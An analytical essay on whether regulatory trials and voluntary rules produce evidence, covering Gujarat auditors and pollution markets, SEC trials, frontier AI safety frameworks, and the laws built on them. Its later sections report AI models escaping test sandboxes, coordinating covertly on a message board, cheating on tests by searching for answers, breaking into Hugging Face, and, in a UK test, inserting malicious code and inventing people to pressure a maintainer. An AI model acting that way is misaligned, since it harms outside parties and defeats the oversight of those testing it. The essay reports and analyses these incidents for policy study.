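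The fee trial would have been a good experiment, with random assignment, a large control group, six months of measurements before and after, and no way for the exchanges to choose which shares it covered. The court objected that the regulator was imposing it without a possible rule in mind. A regulator that wants to compel companies to take part in a trial therefore has to commit to a possible rule before it has the evidence, and then take care not to treat the trial as a formality.

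### Auditors whom the factories don't choose

In all of these stock market trials, the most important outcomes were prices and trades, which computers record automatically. Most regulators have no such record and depend on a person who visits a site and writes down a number. The company being inspected often pays that person.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit of their emissions since the 1990s. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution control board. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and chance put 233 of them under the new system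 for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool of money, and not the factory, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent technical institutes returned to some factories and repeated a random selection of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

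Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as they would if auditors were making up figures good enough to pass.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Like the German banks, the auditors responded to what they stood to gain. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest people getting the work.

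Factories under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) This average effect was modest and came mainly from the factories with the highest readings. The researchers measured emissions in a separate survey at the end of the trial, so the result does not depend on the auditors' honesty. Both groups faced the same emissions limits, and changing the measurement alone made the existing rule work better.

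The trial can't show which of the first three changes mattered most, because every factory in the test group had all of them at once. This is important because the changes differ in cost. Assigning auditors at random is cheap, but somebody has to fund the pool that pays them, and repeated readings require more engineers. A regulator could cover both costs by charging factories a standard levy, so that they still paid for the audits without choosing the auditors.

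An agency can also keep measurement independent of the staff who write the rule. Kay and Migueis report that the SEC assigns some economists to help draft a rule and others to evaluate it. They note that this takes more staff, and that evaluators who stay out of the drafting may miss the chance to make the rule easier to evaluate.

### A market for pollution in Surat

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial in the same state that tested a new rule as well as new measurements. The pollution board ran the trial with 317 factories in Surat, a centre of the textile industry. Under the existing rule, each factory had to keep the concentration of particles in its smoke below a fixed limit. About half of the factories were randomly assigned to an emissions market instead. The board capped the group's total emissions and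 issued permits up to that amount, most of them free. Each factory in the market had to hold enough permits to cover its emissions. A factory that could cut pollution cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that could not.

Factories in both groups had to install monitors that recorded their emissions continuously and sent the readings to the board. This was sensible, because if only the factories in the market had been monitored this closely, nobody could have separated the effect of the market from the effect of being watched. The monitors sat on the factories' own chimneys, though, so the board still had to guard against broken or badly calibrated equipment.

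Factories in the market emitted 20–30% less than the control group. They held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, whereas factories under the fixed limits complied about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also estimated that the market cut the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by 11%.

The cost estimate rests on better evidence than the survey American meat inspectors used, which covered 12 chicken plants. The researchers worked out each factory's costs of cutting pollution from its offers to buy and sell permits. A factory that exaggerated those costs in a survey would lose nothing, but one that bid too much for a permit might have to pay that price. Bids can still be misleading if factories are trying to move the market price.

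The factories did little to design the rule. Their main influence was through their bids, which helped set permit prices. The board and the researchers designed the market, and the board made it compulsory for randomly selected factories. Surat is therefore good evidence that a regulator can test a compulsory rule on companies fairly, but it provides little evidence about co-design. The tick-size trial comes closest to testing co-design, since companies drafted it and the shares it covered were chosen at random, but the companies also collected much of the data. None of these cases combines drafting by companies, random assignment and fully independent measurement. The case for combining them rests on the separate results and on there being no obvious reason why one part would stop another from working.

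### Expecting the final rule

Random assignment determines which companies come under a rule during a trial, but all of them may care about the rule that comes afterwards. Chemla and Hennessy showed that this can distort even a perfectly randomised trial. Better measurement does not help, because the distortion is in how companies actually behave.

The missing research on small companies may be an example. The Financial Economists Roundtable points out that hiring analysts is expensive and risky for a broker that expects the larger tick to disappear after two years. The trial alone therefore cannot show whether larger ticks fail to pay for research in general or only when they are temporary. The Roundtable thinks the first is more likely, because brokers can trade on a rival's research without paying for it, so higher profits give none of them much reason to produce more.

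Some commenters had anticipated this problem and warned that firms might stop trading the test shares instead of reprogramming their systems for a one-year experiment. The SEC made that less likely by extending the test to two years, though four commenters had wanted five.

Kay and Migueis note that companies in the control group may also adjust to a rule before it applies to them, because they expect to be next. Suppose a pollution market cuts emissions by 25%, but half of the factories in the control group expect to join it soon and make half of that cut in advance. For every 100 units they used to emit, the market's factories now emit 75 and the control group about 94, so the measured cut is about 20%. The measured cut can also be too large, because a control factory that expects to receive more free permits if its past emissions are high has a reason to keep polluting until the board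 hands them out.

Random assignment and honest auditors also do not prevent strategic effort, since a company can spend extra money to achieve a result that an auditor will then record correctly. The Roundtable adds that participants in financial trials always know which rules they are under, and may have strong views about the outcome and be able to coordinate.

The law makes the distortion that Chemla and Hennessy describe harder to avoid. The distortion grows as the link between a trial and a future rule tightens, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the SEC's fee trial because the trial had no such link. Of the three lawful routes, phasing in a rule creates the closest link, since every company knows that the rule is coming and roughly when.

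How much this matters depends on how quickly a rule's effects appear. When the SEC introduced one-cent price steps in stages, trading costs changed almost at once, so a gap of a few months between the first shares and the last was enough to measure the change. Most banking rules work over years, as Kay and Migueis point out, and banks often start preparing before a rule takes effect. By the time such a rule has had its full effect on the first group, the control group is usually subject to it too.

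## Frontier AI safety frameworks and the laws built on them

In most of the cases so far, a regulator wanted a rule and brought companies in to help. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, companies wrote the rules first and governments then built laws on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first of these safety policies in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that another 11 companies have since adopted similar policies. They describe the policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

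### What a framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models and responding if they prove dangerous. It sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how staff will test for them, what safeguards each ability requires, and who decides whether to proceed with a model.

The definitions are called capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers for every kind of risk it covers except harmful manipulation. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does. A tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new weapon, or can do all the engineering itself when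 connected to laboratory equipment. Fixing the counterfactual baseline at 2021 is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the best tools already on the market, every new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Developers cannot test for these abilities directly by letting novices build weapons, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and simulated tasks. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold, so staff also consult experts and sometimes commission more expensive outside tests. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

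Safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, limits on who can use a model, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's own framework ties safeguards to two thresholds, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards during development.

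The company itself decides whether the safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels and defined the early ones in detail, but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do. It also committed to pause development or release if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

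In its account of how the policy had worked, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that making safeguards a condition of launch would lead its own staff to develop them faster, that other companies would copy the policy, and that governments might turn it into law. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act as well.

Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had built better filters to meet level 3, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic's example probably helped, but it wasn't the only influence. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI credits the original idea to METR, a non-profit that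 tests AI models.

Anthropic also changed its own requirements. According to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month level 3 first applied to a model, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding how demanding its own requirements should be.

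### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund compared the two versions:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
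| How far ahead it specifies safeguards | Two levels beyond current models | One level |
| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic publishes | Test results and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It committed to keep level 3 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar.

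One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models had begun passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic said that uncertain evidence made a weak case for asking other companies to act.

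Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strongest standard for protecting model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It added that if it paused while its rivals continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful developers might take the lead.

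Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This incentive matters especially to anyone using the policy as evidence. German banks had a similar incentive to understate the risk of their loans. Removing the penalty should make Anthropic's reports more candid, but it also makes the rule much weaker.

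### The critics' reply

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. He quotes a comment from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but that people should still hold it accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never trusted it.

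Anthropic's defenders point out that the commitment had always been conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version went much further by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, but said the new commitments still had some weight because outsiders could verify more of them.

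Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still worried that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress, and that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

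Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to act on it, which limits what a government can learn from the policy. From 2023 to 2026, the company tested only the parts it could meet at reasonable cost. The American nuclear pilot had a similar gap because it left out the worst performers.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. In April it clarified that it could still pause if it saw fit. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Outside review is otherwise compulsory only in narrow circumstances, and as of February no Anthropic model had met those conditions. Version 3.3, dated May 26, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

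### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI has had its own exception since April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions it set itself, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

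The condition on overall risk is the weakest, because several companies could satisfy it in turn. Suppose four developers follow strict safeguards and a fifth doesn't. Each of the four could reason that the fifth has already created the danger, so relaxing its own safeguards would add very little. If all four do so, most users will be using models with weaker safeguards, even though no company has broken a promise. The requirement that a company keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far this can go, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met all four conditions.

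Such clauses also complicate any test of a safety rule. If one developer's safeguards depend on what the others do, a rule that binds some of them will change the behaviour of the rest. The SEC's stock market trials had the same problem.

### California turns the frameworks into law

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut down their models. Many technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

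Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a testing agreement with the federal government. Industry groups argued that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government. Companies did not write the text of SB 53, but its main requirement, that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, came from the companies' own practice. Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

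Under the law, each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but has little power over a company that writes weak ones. This gives developers a reason to promise less than they intend to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document for the law and another for their own purposes. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the baseline requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than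 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework, and OpenAI presents the important ones to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

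Keeping two documents is a reasonable way to handle different legal definitions. But experience with the voluntary policies, which inspired the law, is then weaker evidence of how the documents enforced by the law will work. Even if Anthropic's staff worked harder on safeguards because its 2023 policy could have required a pause, lawmakers cannot assume that a compliance document written to meet a legal minimum will have the same effect.

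### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result while calling for a federal law. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53.

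The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, by contrast requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, and almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners, commented on successive versions. Developers also met separately with the drafters. Shortly before the code came out in July 2025, dozens of European companies asked the Commission to delay parts of the act for two years.

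Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code, though Google warned that the code might slow down AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the act also binds Meta, which did not sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other developers must find another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Comparing signatories with Meta would therefore be a poor way to measure the law's effect, because the law applies to all of them. It would be a poor measure of the code's effect too, because companies chose whether to sign, as hospitals chose whether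 to join Medicare's voluntary programmes.

### The claim that the law will produce evidence

Supporters of SB 53 expect it to help governments decide what to do next. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-writers say that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by "generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The writers call the law an experiment that can offer real-world evidence for federal policy.

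SB 53 can produce evidence about risks without a comparison group. Officials can learn what models have done from incident reports, and something about what models can do from developers' test results. It is much harder to find out whether the law makes AI safer. SB 53 applied to all large developers on the same day, so California has no similar developers outside the law to compare them with. Most of them had also published frameworks before the law existed, which makes it hard to tell what they would have done without it. The evaluators of England's deal with the drinks industry had the same difficulty.

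The Carnegie writers want California to build on the law by strengthening its capacity to assess models and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The disclosures' value as evidence will depend largely on how far officials can check the companies.

The report notes that some of its contributors have since joined companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic. He also co-led the group whose 2025 report first outlined the "trust but verify" approach. Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has gone to the state office that receives incident reports. All three worked on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests the moves affected it. But few people understand frontier AI well enough to judge these laws, and developers want to hire them. Governments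 may find it hard to recruit assessors who have never worked for a developer and don't expect to.

### Two answers in the autumn of 2026

During 2026 AI models repeatedly escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. The federal government and California responded in opposite ways.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump also presented as an accord on "super intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with the power to enforce those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review the findings.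 Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports, from accounts by Semafor and Politico, that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and he and officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Meta, which had refused the EU's code drafted by independent experts, led the drafting of an American agreement that has no penalties.

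The agreement may become the basis for a law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress later cites the signatories' experience as grounds for a law, it will be relying on six companies that volunteered and a text that one of them drafted. The article also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had promised to, so some of the good results would have come without the agreement.

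In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

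The signatories have since added dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that on December 3 the White House published these commitments, which remain voluntary:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

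The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors missed most of the violations.

California's governor took the other side. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations on November 18. The main one is that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and release.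 The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

A state agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, two of them university professors. None of the four was listed as working for an AI developer, although one had been an early product leader at Google. The companies therefore had much less influence over this text than over the White House agreement. The state also loses some of their knowledge, which it will need to decide where a baseline should be. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, could not tell whether some of them had crossed its biological threshold.

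The recommendations are not yet binding. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI companies, wants Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers before then.

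## What the record of AI safety frameworks can and cannot show

A lawmaker who builds a law on frontier AI safety frameworks relies on four claims about them:

1. AI companies adopt frameworks.
2. The frameworks are sound on paper.
3. Companies follow them.
4. Following them reduces harm.

There is less evidence for the claims further down the list. Anyone can check the first by counting published documents, but checking the last requires estimating what the same companies' models would have done without a framework.

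### Counting the adopters

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. The count is sound, but it gives detailed and vague policies the same weight. Companies also had outside reasons to publish. Their frameworks followed a 2024 government summit on AI safety in Seoul, and laws in California and the EU now call for one, so further growth would be weak evidence of companies' willingness to publish.

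Adopting a framework is also easiest for the companies whose promises matter least, because frameworks usually require expensive safeguards only once a model crosses a danger threshold. A company whose models are far below the thresholds can publish a framework without changing anything. This is selection on levels, as with the low-cost hospitals that stayed in Medicare's programme.

### Scoring the documents

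*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One criterion is whether the company has an executive dedicated to managing risk. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, the passages that support it and the reasons for it, so readers can check the judgements.

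Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The table compares the median with what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
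| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Overall, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could score much higher now. This is good evidence that a company could adopt any single practice, because at least one has already committed to it, but no company has committed to all of them. Each presumably chose the practices that were easiest for it, so the whole set might be harder for a typical company to adopt than the table suggests.

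Some of the gaps matter more than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. On the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research still to be done. Seven of the 12 got no credit for internal audit.

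A low score doesn't show that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They accept that the scoring involves judgement, and that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Their criteria also follow a model of risk management that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others earlier that year. Other experts might have given more weight to the quality of the tests and less to audits and committees.

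These doubts do not undermine the main conclusion of Stelling and colleagues, which rests on the frameworks' wording. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often apply to the most important decisions, including whether to pause. They therefore think that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. This is a problem for California, which can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but must first show what the developer promised.

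### Keeping promises

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises concerns an older set, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

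These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it scores zero. Companies also have better reasons to keep quiet about security than about any other subject. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their promises than that companies break them.

There is some direct evidence that companies follow their frameworks. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make a biological weapon. Their frameworks called for this, and the safeguards cost money and annoyed some users. But the companies chose the tests, interpreted the results and reported their own response.

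A company can also raise its compliance rate by changing its promises. If it keeps seven of its ten commitments and then deletes the other three, its rate rises from 70% to 100% with no change in its conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic publishes a list of its revisions. Anyone measuring compliance over several years would have to score each company against both its current framework and the version in force when it first made each promise.

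Outsiders have begun to accuse companies of breaking their frameworks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over a model. This is an allegation, but a useful one, because anybody can check whether a company has published a document.

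### OpenAI's tests and the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack by having them break into software and retrieve hidden answers. It had disconnected them from the internet, but they got out through a service meant only to supply software packages, left messages for one another there, and searched for the answers online. One internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

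OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and staff traced the activity to the hacking tests, but the people on call advised that the tests could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The models found a new route the next day and were inside Hugging Face's production systems by July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later.

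Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The article is a *New York Times* report based on the employees' e-mails. According to further passages quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. OpenAI says that it takes safety seriously and acts promptly on reported problems.

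OpenAI may not have broken its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only for a model with "Critical" capability. The model behind the hack was for internal use, so if it was below the Critical threshold, OpenAI could comply with that part of the framework while running the model without the filters, instructions and monitoring that protect its public products. OpenAI left these off partly because it wanted to measure the model's full ability. The warnings it missed are harder to excuse. A framework that relies on company leaders to judge whether safeguards are adequate works only if those leaders listen when staff say they are not.

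The case is much stronger evidence that the framework was inadequate. Its main protections applied at release, and the damage happened before that. OpenAI has in effect accepted this, since it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring (software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises alerts) whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, can use tools in training or tests.

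The law, SB 53, had the same gap and did not cover the hack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The case may bring out internal documents, which would be better evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew than any account the company writes.

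Outside investigators have had limited access so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 copies of the models had used the message board, though each was supposed to be working alone. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that OpenAI had limited its scope to July 7 to 13. The ignored alert and the first sightings of the message board came before that, so the company's own review is the main source on the events that reflect worst on it.

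### The British test in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

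AISI had switched on internet access and had the companies' hacking filters switched off to learn what the models could do at their most dangerous. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so a model might believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise, though models also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI broke its framework, but the runs do give some evidence about whether the frameworks were adequate. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to behave well, and with the filters off, that training was one of the few protections left. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

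The figures from these runs don't give a rate for ordinary use. Nine out of 43 is 21%, and allowing for chance alone, the true rate in this exercise could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range is too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent, but some models found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

### Whether following a framework reduces harm

Some of the evidence is encouraging. After the hack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the surrounding systems while working on these tasks. The instructions and software used with ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The first result comes from a sound kind of comparison, with and without the safeguards. The second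 is weaker because OpenAI had studied the hack closely and improved its monitoring before making the estimate.

But this is evidence about safeguards, and a framework is a promise to use them. Its effect on harm is roughly

effect of the framework = a × s

where a is the share of dangerous situations in which the framework makes a company use a safeguard it would otherwise have left out, and s is the share of harm that the safeguard prevents. Suppose safeguards prevent 99% of break-ins, but the company would have used them in 95% of situations anyway, to protect its customers and its reputation. If the framework covers the rest, it prevents about 5% of the break-ins. If the remaining situations are internal tests that the framework leaves out, it prevents none. The evaluators of England's deal with the drinks industry were asking about a when they sorted companies' actions into those the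 deal had caused and those it had not.

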